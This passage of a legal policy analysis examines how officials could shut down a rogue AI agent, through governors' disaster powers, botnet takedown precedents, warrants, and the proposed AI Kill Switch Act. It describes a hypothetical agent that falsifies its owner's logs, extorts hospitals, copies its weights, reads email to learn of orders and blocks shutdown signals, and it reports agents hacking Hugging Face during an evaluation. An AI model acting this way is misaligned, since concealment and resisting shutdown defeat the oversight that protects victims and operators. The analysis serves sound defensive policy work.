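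Legislators could close this gap cheaply, by promising that a utility that obeys an order will not pay for someone else's mistake.

### Governors and their disaster powers

Colgan and colleagues' claim covers state as well as federal officials, and the strongest challenge to it comes from governors' broad disaster powers, which lie outside electricity law. Texas law expressly counts a "cybersecurity event" that causes or threatens widespread or severe harm as a disaster. Once the governor has declared a disaster, the state can commandeer private property if it pays compensation. A governor who took over a data center could have every machine in it switched off, even if the site had backup generators.

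Virginia's governor can issue emergency orders that restrict the distribution and use of fuel and other goods and services. Such an order might cover the electricity supply, and would more clearly cover the diesel deliveries that a building on backup power depends on.

Lawyers for the data center would contest the use of both laws, arguing that a series of suspicious consulting fees is not a disaster and that a governor does not need emergency powers when a judge is available. Legislatures wrote these laws with hurricanes, fuel shortages and attacks on government computers in mind, and governors do not appear to have used them to stop a privately owned AI. A governor would also need to know which building to seize and that it was in the governor's own state.

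Even so, a governor can use these powers quickly, and they can apply to the operator and the fuel supply as well as the power lines. In a serious enough case, a governor who had good evidence and knew where the AI was running would have a better legal argument than an Energy Secretary who tried to cut off electricity using a power meant for delivering it.

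## Court orders against computers and networks

Federal judges have ordered criminals' computers off the internet within a day of the government's request, without warning the people who ran them. If a rogue AI's deployer and data center operator both refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown. Past cases support that view, though investigators needed far longer to find the computers and gather evidence than judges needed to rule.

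Most of the cases concern botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take instructions from criminals' servers.

### Coreflood, April 2011

The Coreflood program recorded what people typed on infected Windows computers, and its operators used the stolen passwords to empty bank accounts. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, the botnet had probably run for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers.

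Federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil suit against the operators of the Coreflood botnet on April 11, 2011, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. They did not know who the operators were, so they sued 13 "John Does" for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. They also obtained criminal warrants to seize the botnet's servers and 29 domain names that infected computers used to find those servers.

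The next day a judge granted a temporary restraining order, which applies until the court can hold a proper hearing. The judge let the government run substitute servers because seizing the original ones would not have stopped Coreflood, which kept collecting passwords even when no server responded. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, a substitute server sent a command to stop the program. Owners of infected computers could opt out.

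The FBI seized five servers and started two substitutes on April 12, one day after the government filed suit, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The government emailed the court papers to the defendants on April 13, after they had lost control of the servers.

By April 22, the number of daily signals from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent. The stop command explains only part of the drop, since signals from abroad, where the government did not send it, also fell, by more than 75 percent. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies had caught up with it, and victims were cleaning their machines. The command mainly gave victims time to make repairs. *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), by an FBI agent on the case, describes a hospital network that found about 2,000 of its 14,000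 computers infected. Its staff could concentrate on repairs because the program had already stopped sending out data.

The government was able to take over Coreflood because the program obeyed whichever server answered at the right address. An AI agent works out its next step by running its own model, so nobody could stop it by impersonating its server. The seizure of Coreflood's command servers is a better guide, because those servers correspond to the machines that hold a rogue agent's weights. If officers seized those machines, any programs the agent had planted on victims' computers would be left without instructions.

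### An order to data centers: the 3FN case of 2009

An older case is closer to the extortion example because the judge gave orders directly to data centers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Pricewert, a shell company that rented out servers under the name 3FN. The agency accused it of knowingly hosting child pornography and botnet servers, and of helping criminals run botnets. Many of 3FN's machines were in another company's data center in San Jose.

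The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009) is dated June 1, and the judge granted the request the next day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required data centers to disconnect 3FN's machines from the internet and all other networks, secure the area around them, and suspend the access credentials of 3FN's staff. It also required the companies that connected 3FN to the internet to cut it off. The order barred the data centers and these companies from telling 3FN beforehand, and it allowed federal agents to enter the buildings to check compliance.

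The judge did not include cutting the power among the required steps, and wanted the data on the machines preserved. In an order against a rogue AI, a judge could add that step in one sentence.

The data centers and internet providers obeyed, and 3FN's machines at three sites went offline. The websites of customers who had apparently done nothing wrong went offline too. One customer said he and his company were losing thousands of dollars a day. On June 15 the judge appointed a receiver, an independent manager, to return innocent customers' data, with $25,000 from the FTC to start the work. The receiver got 59 claims, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010). By January 2010, only three claimants still seemed to be without their data.

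The judge did not know about these customers when he signed the order. He could repair most of the damage afterward because they were running websites. If one of them had stored a hospital's records on the same machines, two weeks would have been much too long.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks because 3FN never defended itself in court and the data centers did not resist the order. The FTC also distinguished 3FN, which it accused of actively helping criminals, from providers that unknowingly host illegal material. The firm in the extortion example has been deceived by its own agent, so at first it would look more like one of those providers.

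### Flax Typhoon, September 2024

In a more recent case, the hackers noticed the FBI's operation and fought back. Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Flax Typhoon had taken over more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. A judge granted the FBI a warrant on September 9, according to the newsletter tuzarapost. The FBI took control of the hackers' servers, sent disabling commands to the infected devices and announced the operation on September 18. CyberScoop placed the operation in the week before the announcement, so the FBI acted within days of getting the warrant.

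According to Security Boulevard's *FBI Disrupts Another Massive Chinese-Linked Botnet* (2024), the hackers responded to the operation by trying to move their devices to new servers and flooding the agencies with internet traffic, but neither tactic worked. A rogue agent could react much faster, but it would need a machine powerful enough to run a frontier model, whereas almost any cheap server can direct a botnet.

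The same botnet had formed in May 2020, more than four years before the FBI disrupted it, according to the national security site Lawfare. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced on November 12, 2026, that officials had removed Gootloader, a program that gave ransomware gangs access to victims' computers, from over 100 servers, eight years after it first appeared. A botnet can do harm for years before anyone asks a judge for help, though investigators might move faster against an AI agent that was attacking hospitals.

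### What a judge must see

| Tool | What the government must show | Who must obey | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order without notice | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable harm before the other side can be heard, and a good chance of winning the case | The defendant, and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant after learning of the order | About a day in past cases |
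| Search and seizure warrant | Probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime, or property used in one, is in a particular place | Officers carry it out themselves; the occupants must let them | Minutes to hours once the papers are ready |
| All Writs Act order | An existing case or warrant that needs a third party's help, and a reasonable burden on that party | The third party named in the order | Same day if simple, weeks if contested |

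A restraining order without notice normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. In the case of another botnet, Kelihos, prosecutors filed the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017) on April 4, and the US District Court for the District of Alaska issued its *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2017) the next day. The government does not have to post a bond to cover the losses of someone it wrongly restrains, as private plaintiffs usually do.

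The government still needs a defendant who is breaking the law. Prosecutors relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception in the Kelihos case, and fraud requires a person who intends to deceive. A firm that believes its agent's false logs does not intend to deceive anyone, and nobody can prosecute a program. The FTC's law on unfair business practices fits better because it covers substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, whatever the company intended. The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a firm that kept its agent running after a hospital had complained.

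Victims could also go to court themselves. Google sued 25 unknown defendants over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, and won a preliminary injunction from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (*Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2025). A hospital chain or a cloud company could try the same against whoever was running the agent.

A warrant is in some ways the more powerful tool, since officers who seize a computer can switch it off and do not have to show that its owner has done anything wrong. Since 2016, federal rules have also let a judge approve a remote search when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent commands to routers hijacked by Russian military intelligence in homes and offices across more than 23 states. A similar operation could remove a rogue agent's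 programs from its victims' computers while officers went to the data center.

A warrant also requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred. Early in an investigation, the break-ins look like the work of a human hacker, so that requirement would be easy to meet. If investigators later became certain that no person had intended the break-ins, a defense lawyer could argue that there had been no crime. The best time to request a warrant may therefore be before anyone is sure that the hacker is an AI.

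The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialed from certain phones. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the FBI needed its help.

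Courts have not settled how far they can go in ordering companies to provide unusual help. On February 16, 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and a judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request that month. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the California case after 41 days, so no higher court ruled on the order.

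### Which company should get the order?

The deployer is the obvious defendant. It can shut the machines down remotely if it still controls them, and a judge can hold it in contempt if it refuses. But an order to the deployer may warn the agent. The government notified Coreflood's operators by email, and doing the same with a deployer would be a serious mistake if the agent could read its inbox. The deployer might also be unable to obey because the agent has locked it out.

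The data center operator is a better choice. Its main reason for hesitating is that a tenant might sue it for unplugging the tenant's machines, and a court order removes that reason by giving it a very good defense. Under the 3FN order, a data center that kept serving 3FN after learning of the order counted as one of 3FN's representatives and was bound by the same prohibitions. An operator who disputed that reading could ask the judge to change the order. Meanwhile, officers with a warrant could enter the building and switch off the machines without the operator's help.

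The utility is the worst choice of the three. It sells electricity to the building's owner and has no dealings with the firm. Prosecutors could argue that Dominion opens breakers every day, and cite the 1977 telephone case, which also involved a regulated utility and a fairly routine task. The company could reply that regulators have already set rules for when it may disconnect a customer, and that a general law from 1789 should not override them.

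The bigger obstacle would probably be showing that the order is necessary. A judge would ask why the government wanted to cut off a whole building when the operator could unplug one tenant. If the government answered that the operator had refused, the judge could send US marshals to the building, where they would have to go anyway to deal with the generators. A court order to the utility makes sense mainly if officers cannot get inside. Otherwise, officials would do better to use the court's help to reach the machines than to cut power through the grid.

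State officials have similar choices. A state attorney general can ask a state judge for a restraining order, and local police can get a search warrant.

### Evidence when the logs are false

The firm's logs show nothing wrong, so the government would have to build its case from other companies' records. The FTC did much the same against 3FN in 2009. Its evidence came from its own staff, a NASA investigator, a university researcher, a child protection organization and several groups that track malicious software. The NASA investigator had found chats between 3FN employees and criminals on another company's servers.

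In the extortion example, the victims could supply records of the break-ins and the false invoices. Cloud providers could show which accounts the agent had opened and from where. The data center could measure the traffic leaving the firm's machines without relying on the machines' own reports. An agent with access to hundreds of organizations might tamper with some of these records, but it would have trouble making them all agree.

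Government lawyers who ask for an order without the other side present must tell the judge about facts that hurt their case. They would therefore have to disclose that the firm's logs showed no sign of the break-ins, and an expert would have to explain why the logs were probably false. A good expert could pick a few break-ins that the victims had recorded independently and show that the firm's logs omitted them.

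The judge would only need to find that particular machines were breaking into hospitals and that the attacks would continue, not that the AI had escaped human control. This is a big advantage over schemes that wait for officials to declare a loss of control, since officials may be slow to agree that one has happened.

Investigators may also find the building more easily when lives are at stake. Federal law lets internet companies hand over customer records voluntarily if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital's equipment would probably qualify, but false consulting fees would not, and in that case investigators would need a subpoena or court order for each company's records.

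### Cutting every network path

If officials cannot get into the building, they may try to cut its internet connections from outside. This is the fifth rung of the ladder, and it can fail if they miss one connection.

A judge can address an order to every provider at once, as in the 3FN case, but a provider has to obey only after learning of the order. Somebody still has to identify the providers and find a person at each who can act. If, for illustration, each of a data center's five carriers had an independent 90 percent chance of disconnecting it within a day, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 percent. The data center's operator could instead unplug the firm's network cables, so orders to carriers are needed mainly when the operator refuses or nobody can find the building.

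Internet providers can cut off a hosting company quickly without a court order. McColo, another hosting company popular with criminals, went offline in 2008 after a *Washington Post* reporter showed its providers what it was hosting. But this did not stop criminals who had other hosts. Some of the malicious software on McColo's servers had been communicating with servers at 3FN, which stayed in business until the FTC sued it seven months later.

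Cutting off a shared building would also disconnect tenants who had no chance to object. Two 3FN customers tried to sue the FTC and its lawyers for seizing their data without compensation, but the judge did not let them join the case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, raised a similar concern about an emergency order to keep one person off ChatGPT, because the court had not heard from that person. A judge would probably accept a brief interruption to stop attacks on hospitals, but the government would find it harder to defend an order that kept dozens of uninvolved companies offline for two weeks. This is another reason to target the firm's machines rather than the whole building.

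### The president's power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities without a court order. The president can close radio facilities after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

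This division makes section 706 harder to use against a rogue AI. If an AI were attacking hospitals, a president could plausibly call it a national emergency and then close cell towers and satellite stations. But data centers connect to the internet mostly through fiber-optic cable, which falls under the wire provision if section 706 covers the internet at all.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president shut down computer networks and data centers. The act defines wire communication broadly enough to include cables and related equipment and services. Supporters of a 2010 Senate cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the president nearly unchecked power to close wire communication facilities, and that their bill would be narrower. Critics of this reading reply that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies. A data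 center is harder to fit into the definition than a carrier, because most of its machines compute and store data rather than carry messages for the public.

The words "threat of war" are an even bigger problem in the extortion example, where an American company's product has gone wrong and no foreign state is involved. A president who suspected a foreign government could make the proclamation more honestly. Judges seldom second-guess a president on whether the country faces war, so an order might stay in force long enough to work even if its legal basis was weak. The government would have to compensate the owners.

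No president appears to have used section 706 to close part of the internet. The power could work very fast, but carriers would be obeying such an order for the first time, and their lawyers would be unsure whether it was valid. Officials who already knew which building to disconnect would do better to get a warrant.

### Could a court act within hours?

Courts can be much faster than the botnet cases suggest. Federal courts have judges on call at night and on weekends, and officers can apply for a warrant by telephone. In a 2013 drunk-driving case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in Utah had approved electronic warrants in as little as five minutes. Those were routine requests on standard forms, and a judge would want more time for one about an AI in a shared data center. But if the evidence was good and hospitals were under attack, a judge could probably sign an order the same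 evening.

All the times in this table are estimates for the extortion example, counted from the first victim's complaint:

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the agent to a building | 12 hours | 7 days |
| Collect sworn statements and write the request | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Judge reads it and signs | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Deliver the order and disconnect the machines | 2 hours | 1 day |
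| Total | 22 hours | 12 days |

The estimate that a slow judge would take one day comes from the Coreflood, 3FN and Kelihos cases. The seven days allowed for tracing is about how long it took to connect the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI after Hugging Face noticed it. The other figures are guesses. If investigators already knew the building, the total would fall to between 10 hours and 5 days. An operator who fought the order could add weeks, though a warrant would let officers go in before the dispute ended.

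The claim that officials could not act swiftly and lawfully is therefore stronger for cutting electricity than for a court order to the data center. On the figures above, the judge takes less than a tenth of the time from complaint to shutdown, so faster tracing, or sworn statements that lawyers drafted before the emergency, would help much more than faster courts.

The main objection to this optimism, as Heatmap News pointed out, is that the agent may copy itself while officials are preparing their papers. If the weights took up one terabyte, the agent could send them over a 10-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes, faster than any court could act. Even the quick estimate of 22 hours is useful only if the agent has nowhere suitable to copy itself or does not know that anyone is trying to stop it.

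Officials can do something about the second condition by filing the request under seal, delivering the order on paper and forbidding the operator to tell its tenant. They can also have the operator unplug the network cables before cutting the power. The FTC insisted on secrecy in 2009 because it expected 3FN's customers to move to other providers if warned. Keeping a secret from a rogue agent would be harder, because some of the hospitals and utilities supplying the evidence would be using email systems that the agent had already broken into.

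## The AI Kill Switch Act

The court orders against botnets and rogue hosting companies relied on laws against fraud, illegal interception and unfair business practices, which Congress wrote with people in mind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, is a House bill written for AI. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its own AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would be useful against a rogue AI that a large developer runs on machines it controls. It would probably not stop the extorting agent that Colgan and colleagues describe, because it would not let officials give orders to a data center or a utility.

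### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill applies to a company that operates a powerful AI system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Developing the system must have required more than $100 million worth of computing power at prevailing US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

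The revenue condition has a drafting problem. A model released in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading its developer would be exempt from the law until 2027, and might well have replaced the model by then. A judge would more likely count revenue from the whole product line, but a company facing a large fine would surely argue for the literal reading. The computing condition could also weaken over time. If cloud prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing to develop would count as a $75 million model, and the law would no longer cover it.

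The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, could correct both problems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. It would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. When revising them, it would weigh the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, how companies distribute the weights, and national security, including cybersecurity.

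Lieu said in an August interview that the bill as written does not cover models with publicly downloadable weights (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change the models however they like once they have them. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

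### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA's rules would require each company to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. A company would also have to report an incident to the department within 15 days of learning about it.

A complete shutdown could harm people who depend on the system, so the bill also lists gentler measures, such as slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. CISA would only have to consider requiring companies to adopt this graduated response, although the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), presents it as something the bill would establish.

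The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. CISA would publish standards for carrying one out, but they would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the binding rules. Companies would therefore have to build the shutdown mechanism before seeing the government's advice on how it should work.

Under the Act, a technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency might also be a technical defect. A company could then argue that it owed no penalty because it had repaired the mechanism three weeks after the damage.

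### When officials could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these had occurred outside testing:

- The AI, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
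- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only one of the four requires any harm, which makes this definition of loss of control much looser than RAND's. An agent that hid a failed calculation from its monitor might meet it, so Stix and colleagues' warning about false alarms applies here. But a loose definition also helps with Colgan and colleagues' worry that agreement would be slow, because officials would not have to wait for proof of a catastrophe. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the hidden calculation should not lead to a shutdown.

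The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and could not issue one based only on a credible risk of an incident. That limit may matter little in practice, because the definitions are so broad that an incident will usually have occurred by the time anyone is concerned.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so the secretary would have to put one in the order.

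The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Unlike a grid security order under section 215A, which lapses after 15 days, a shutdown order would have no expiry date.

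Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, equal to a year's revenue from the system for the smallest company covered. The department could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so fines would serve to deter violations rather than to stop a running program. In an emergency, the department would do better to ask the Attorney General to go to a federal judge, as another provision allows. If the judge issued an order against the company, a data center that knowingly helped the company defy it could be in contempt, much as in the 3FN case.

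### The extorting agent under the bill

The table applies the bill to Colgan and colleagues' example of a mid-sized firm running a retrained model on leased machines, and to OpenAI's agents in July.

| Question | Extorting agent | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a company the bill covers? | The developer, but probably not the firm | OpenAI, though it could dispute this for an unreleased model |
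| Was there a covered incident? | Yes, if the retrained agent counts as a covered system | Disputed, because it began in a test |
| Who would receive the order? | The developer, which has no control of the agent | OpenAI, which was already stopping its agents |

The firm would almost certainly earn less than $500 million from its agent. According to a lawyer's analysis in TechTarget, this threshold would probably limit the bill to major AI developers and system builders. If the firm sells clients only the results of the agent's work, it may not be offering the agent to third parties either. CISA might be able to cover such firms by rule, and would have good reason to because cybersecurity is one of the factors it must consider, but it would have to anticipate the case.

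The developer probably meets the conditions, and the bill's effect in this example depends largely on the word "of". The rules would require a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If a licensed copy on another firm's machines still counts as the developer's technology, the license in the example would be unlawful, because it leaves the developer unable to stop what the firm has built. The developer would have to include a remote shutdown mechanism or run the model itself and sell access. If the copy counts as the firm's technology instead, the developer could comply with every rule while the agent continued robbing hospitals.

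Even a remote mechanism might fail, since it would run on machines that the agent may have taken over. The agent could easily block a shutdown signal. It would have more trouble if the model stopped by itself unless the developer renewed its permission every few hours, though anyone with full control of the software might be able to remove that check.

An incident would be easy to show, because the agent gives its owner false logs. That is concealment from a monitoring mechanism, so nobody would have to add up the victims' losses. But the secretary can issue an order only to "the covered entity at issue", which most likely means the developer. If so, the secretary could not order the firm, the data center operator or the utility to do anything.

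The duty to tell operators and users could alert the rogue agent, because the firm is an operator and the agent may be reading its email. In 2009 the FTC had the judge forbid the data centers to warn 3FN, but this bill would make a warning the default. The words "to the extent practicable" leave some room for delay, which the secretary would need to use.

CISA's power to demand documents may be more useful here than its power to order a shutdown. The bill does not limit subpoenas to the companies it covers, so CISA could apparently require cloud providers and data center owners to hand over records showing which machine an account is using and which building that machine is in. Officials could then take the address to a judge and get a warrant. A company could still contest a subpoena, but having one agency with authority to demand records from all of them would be better than having to persuade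 each company separately.

### The Hugging Face breach and the exclusion for tests

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and they cited the breach in their announcement as a reason for the law. But the copy on Lieu's website is stamped as drafted on July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The earlier drafting may explain why the bill fits the case so badly.

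All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and under the bill it must take place in a controlled environment. The department could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach occurred "during an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Roll Call reports that the agents used a GPT model as well, so that objection might not defeat the whole case.

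The government's best answer would be that the break-in happened on the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test. That seems right as a matter of common sense, but the secretary would be making the argument for the first time during an emergency, against a company with excellent lawyers.

Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and companies might test less if they had to report every deception in a laboratory exercise. Congress could limit the exclusion to cases where the system affects only computers whose owners have consented.

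Without that change, the bill could fail to cover most of the incidents that have made it seem urgent. In the August interview, Lieu said the bill had to pass this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization. The accompanying report mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all three companies' models did this hacking during cybersecurity tests.

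If the bill had applied in July, an order would have added little, because OpenAI stopped the tests itself. The reporting deadline might have mattered more in the Medicare case. OpenAI would have had to report that breach within fifteen days of recording it, by August 27 at the latest, which was two weeks before it told the Australian government. But the report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill does not require anyone to inform the victim, so Services Australia would have heard sooner only if American officials had passed the news on.

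### The sponsors' case

Lieu and Moran begin by noting that no current law requires the developer of a powerful model to be able to stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, makes the same point in their announcement. Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that good brakes let cars go faster and that customers will trust developers who can shut down their agents. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability. That figure is less impressive than it looks, since few people would object to an off switch in the abstract.

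The bill is more like a product recall than the car crash testing Lieu compares it to, because it requires no test before release and lets the government act after something has gone wrong. It is fairly modest, since developers could still build what they liked, and most of those that host their own models can presumably stop them already.

The sponsors' better evidence is a June 2026 order from the Commerce Department that told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the models were unavailable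 worldwide for 18 days.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued at the time that the government had shown enormous power over frontier AI but had no coherent rules for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu's bill would supply some, including a list of triggers, a proportionality test, a report to Congress and a route to court.

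The June episode is also relevant to Colgan and colleagues' argument. Federal officials took two frontier models out of service without cutting power, because Anthropic was willing to obey and could cut off its own users. The officials used an export law, and the resulting shutdown was much wider than they had asked for. The same order would not have stopped a licensed copy run by someone else.

The new bill probably would not have authorized the June order. A person who tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack is misusing it, and the model has not necessarily concealed anything or adopted a goal of its own. Amazon's researchers may also have been doing structured testing. The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Anthropic shutdown and the Hugging Face breach, but on a strict reading it would not have let the secretary issue an emergency order in either case.

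### Objections to the bill

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argue in Lawfare that basic questions about AI kill switches remain "dangerously unclear", but their objection applies only partly to this bill. The bill settles fairly well who would use the switch, naming one secretary and two officials to consult. It is also clear about when to use the switch, though the conditions are very broad. The objection is strongest on what the switch would turn off, because the text does not make clear whether "shut down such technology" means only the developer's own service or every licensed copy as well.

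People may not trust the official the Act names. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the concern that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Any administration could be tempted to use it against a company it disliked, and the loose definition of an incident would make a pretext easy to find. A time limit on orders and a requirement that a judge approve any shutdown lasting longer than a few days would be simple safeguards.

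An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that the bill's mandatory technical controls would create new weaknesses in digital infrastructure. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave investigators a way to read the messages. The comparison fits the bill poorly as written, because the company would keep the controls and the government would only send it an order. It would fit much better if CISA required remote shutdown in every licensed copy, because an attacker who stole the shutdown signal could disable a model inside hundreds of businesses at once. However, that version of the bill would also do the most about the extorting agent.

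The piece recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. Liability would at least apply to the mid-sized firm, and would have given it more reason to check its agent's logs against someone else's records.

Suddenly switching off a model that hospitals or utilities use for urgent work is dangerous, but the bill requires CISA to consider that danger and lists a move to backup systems among the possible measures. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the bluntest reaction to the bill, therefore overstates its danger.

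### Does the bill settle how to carry out a shutdown?

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for neglecting implementation, which is partly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act. Much of the bill concerns implementation. It would require companies to maintain the means to stop a model, keep the evidence and prove that they have obeyed, and it would let inspectors visit to check. OpenAI took ten days to find the last running copy of its model, and under the bill a developer that had never considered how to halt all its copies would have to do so within months.

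The criticism is right about every step on the escalation ladder beyond the developer's. The bill strengthens the developer's steps, which are canceling credentials and shutting down the model, but leaves out those of the data center operator, the network companies and the utility. Officials would have no new authority over backup generators and no list of the buildings where large models run. If the developer could not stop the system, nobody could carry out the secretary's order, even though it would be valid.

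Shutdown systems in other industries are more specific. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Those systems work partly because engineers decide in advance which valve should close and at what reading, and then test the system. The paper also describes how kill switches could work at each layer of the AI stack, the hardware and software that an AI system depends on. The bill deals with the layer that the developer controls.

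Congress could extend the act with a short amendment. If the secretary could also send an order to whoever operates the machines running a covered system, the data center in the example would have to switch off the firm's equipment, including its backup power. The operator would need protection from its tenant's lawsuits, as a utility would. The amendment would further reduce the need to cut power through the grid.

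### Other federal proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because the requirement applies to models sold and does not seem to depend on the operator's revenue, it might cover the license in the extortion example better than Lieu's bill does. But it would not help if a developer did not want to use the switch, one of the four failures Colgan and colleagues describe.

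On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Lieu's thresholds address Paul's worry fairly well, but they leave out smaller operators.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to the sponsors' announcement, it would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. The superintelligence ban would not cover the extorting agent, which is only moderately capable, but the new department might give officials someone to contact.

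The FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. States could probably still require data centers to install a separate switch for each tenant, since that law would regulate building owners rather than AI developers. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules.

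The executive branch has relied mostly on voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could usefully ask each company to demonstrate a shutdown, but the companies' promises do not create a power to order one. The administration also has a framework for reviewing advanced models, which it had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear which models the framework covers.

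### The bill's chances in December 2026

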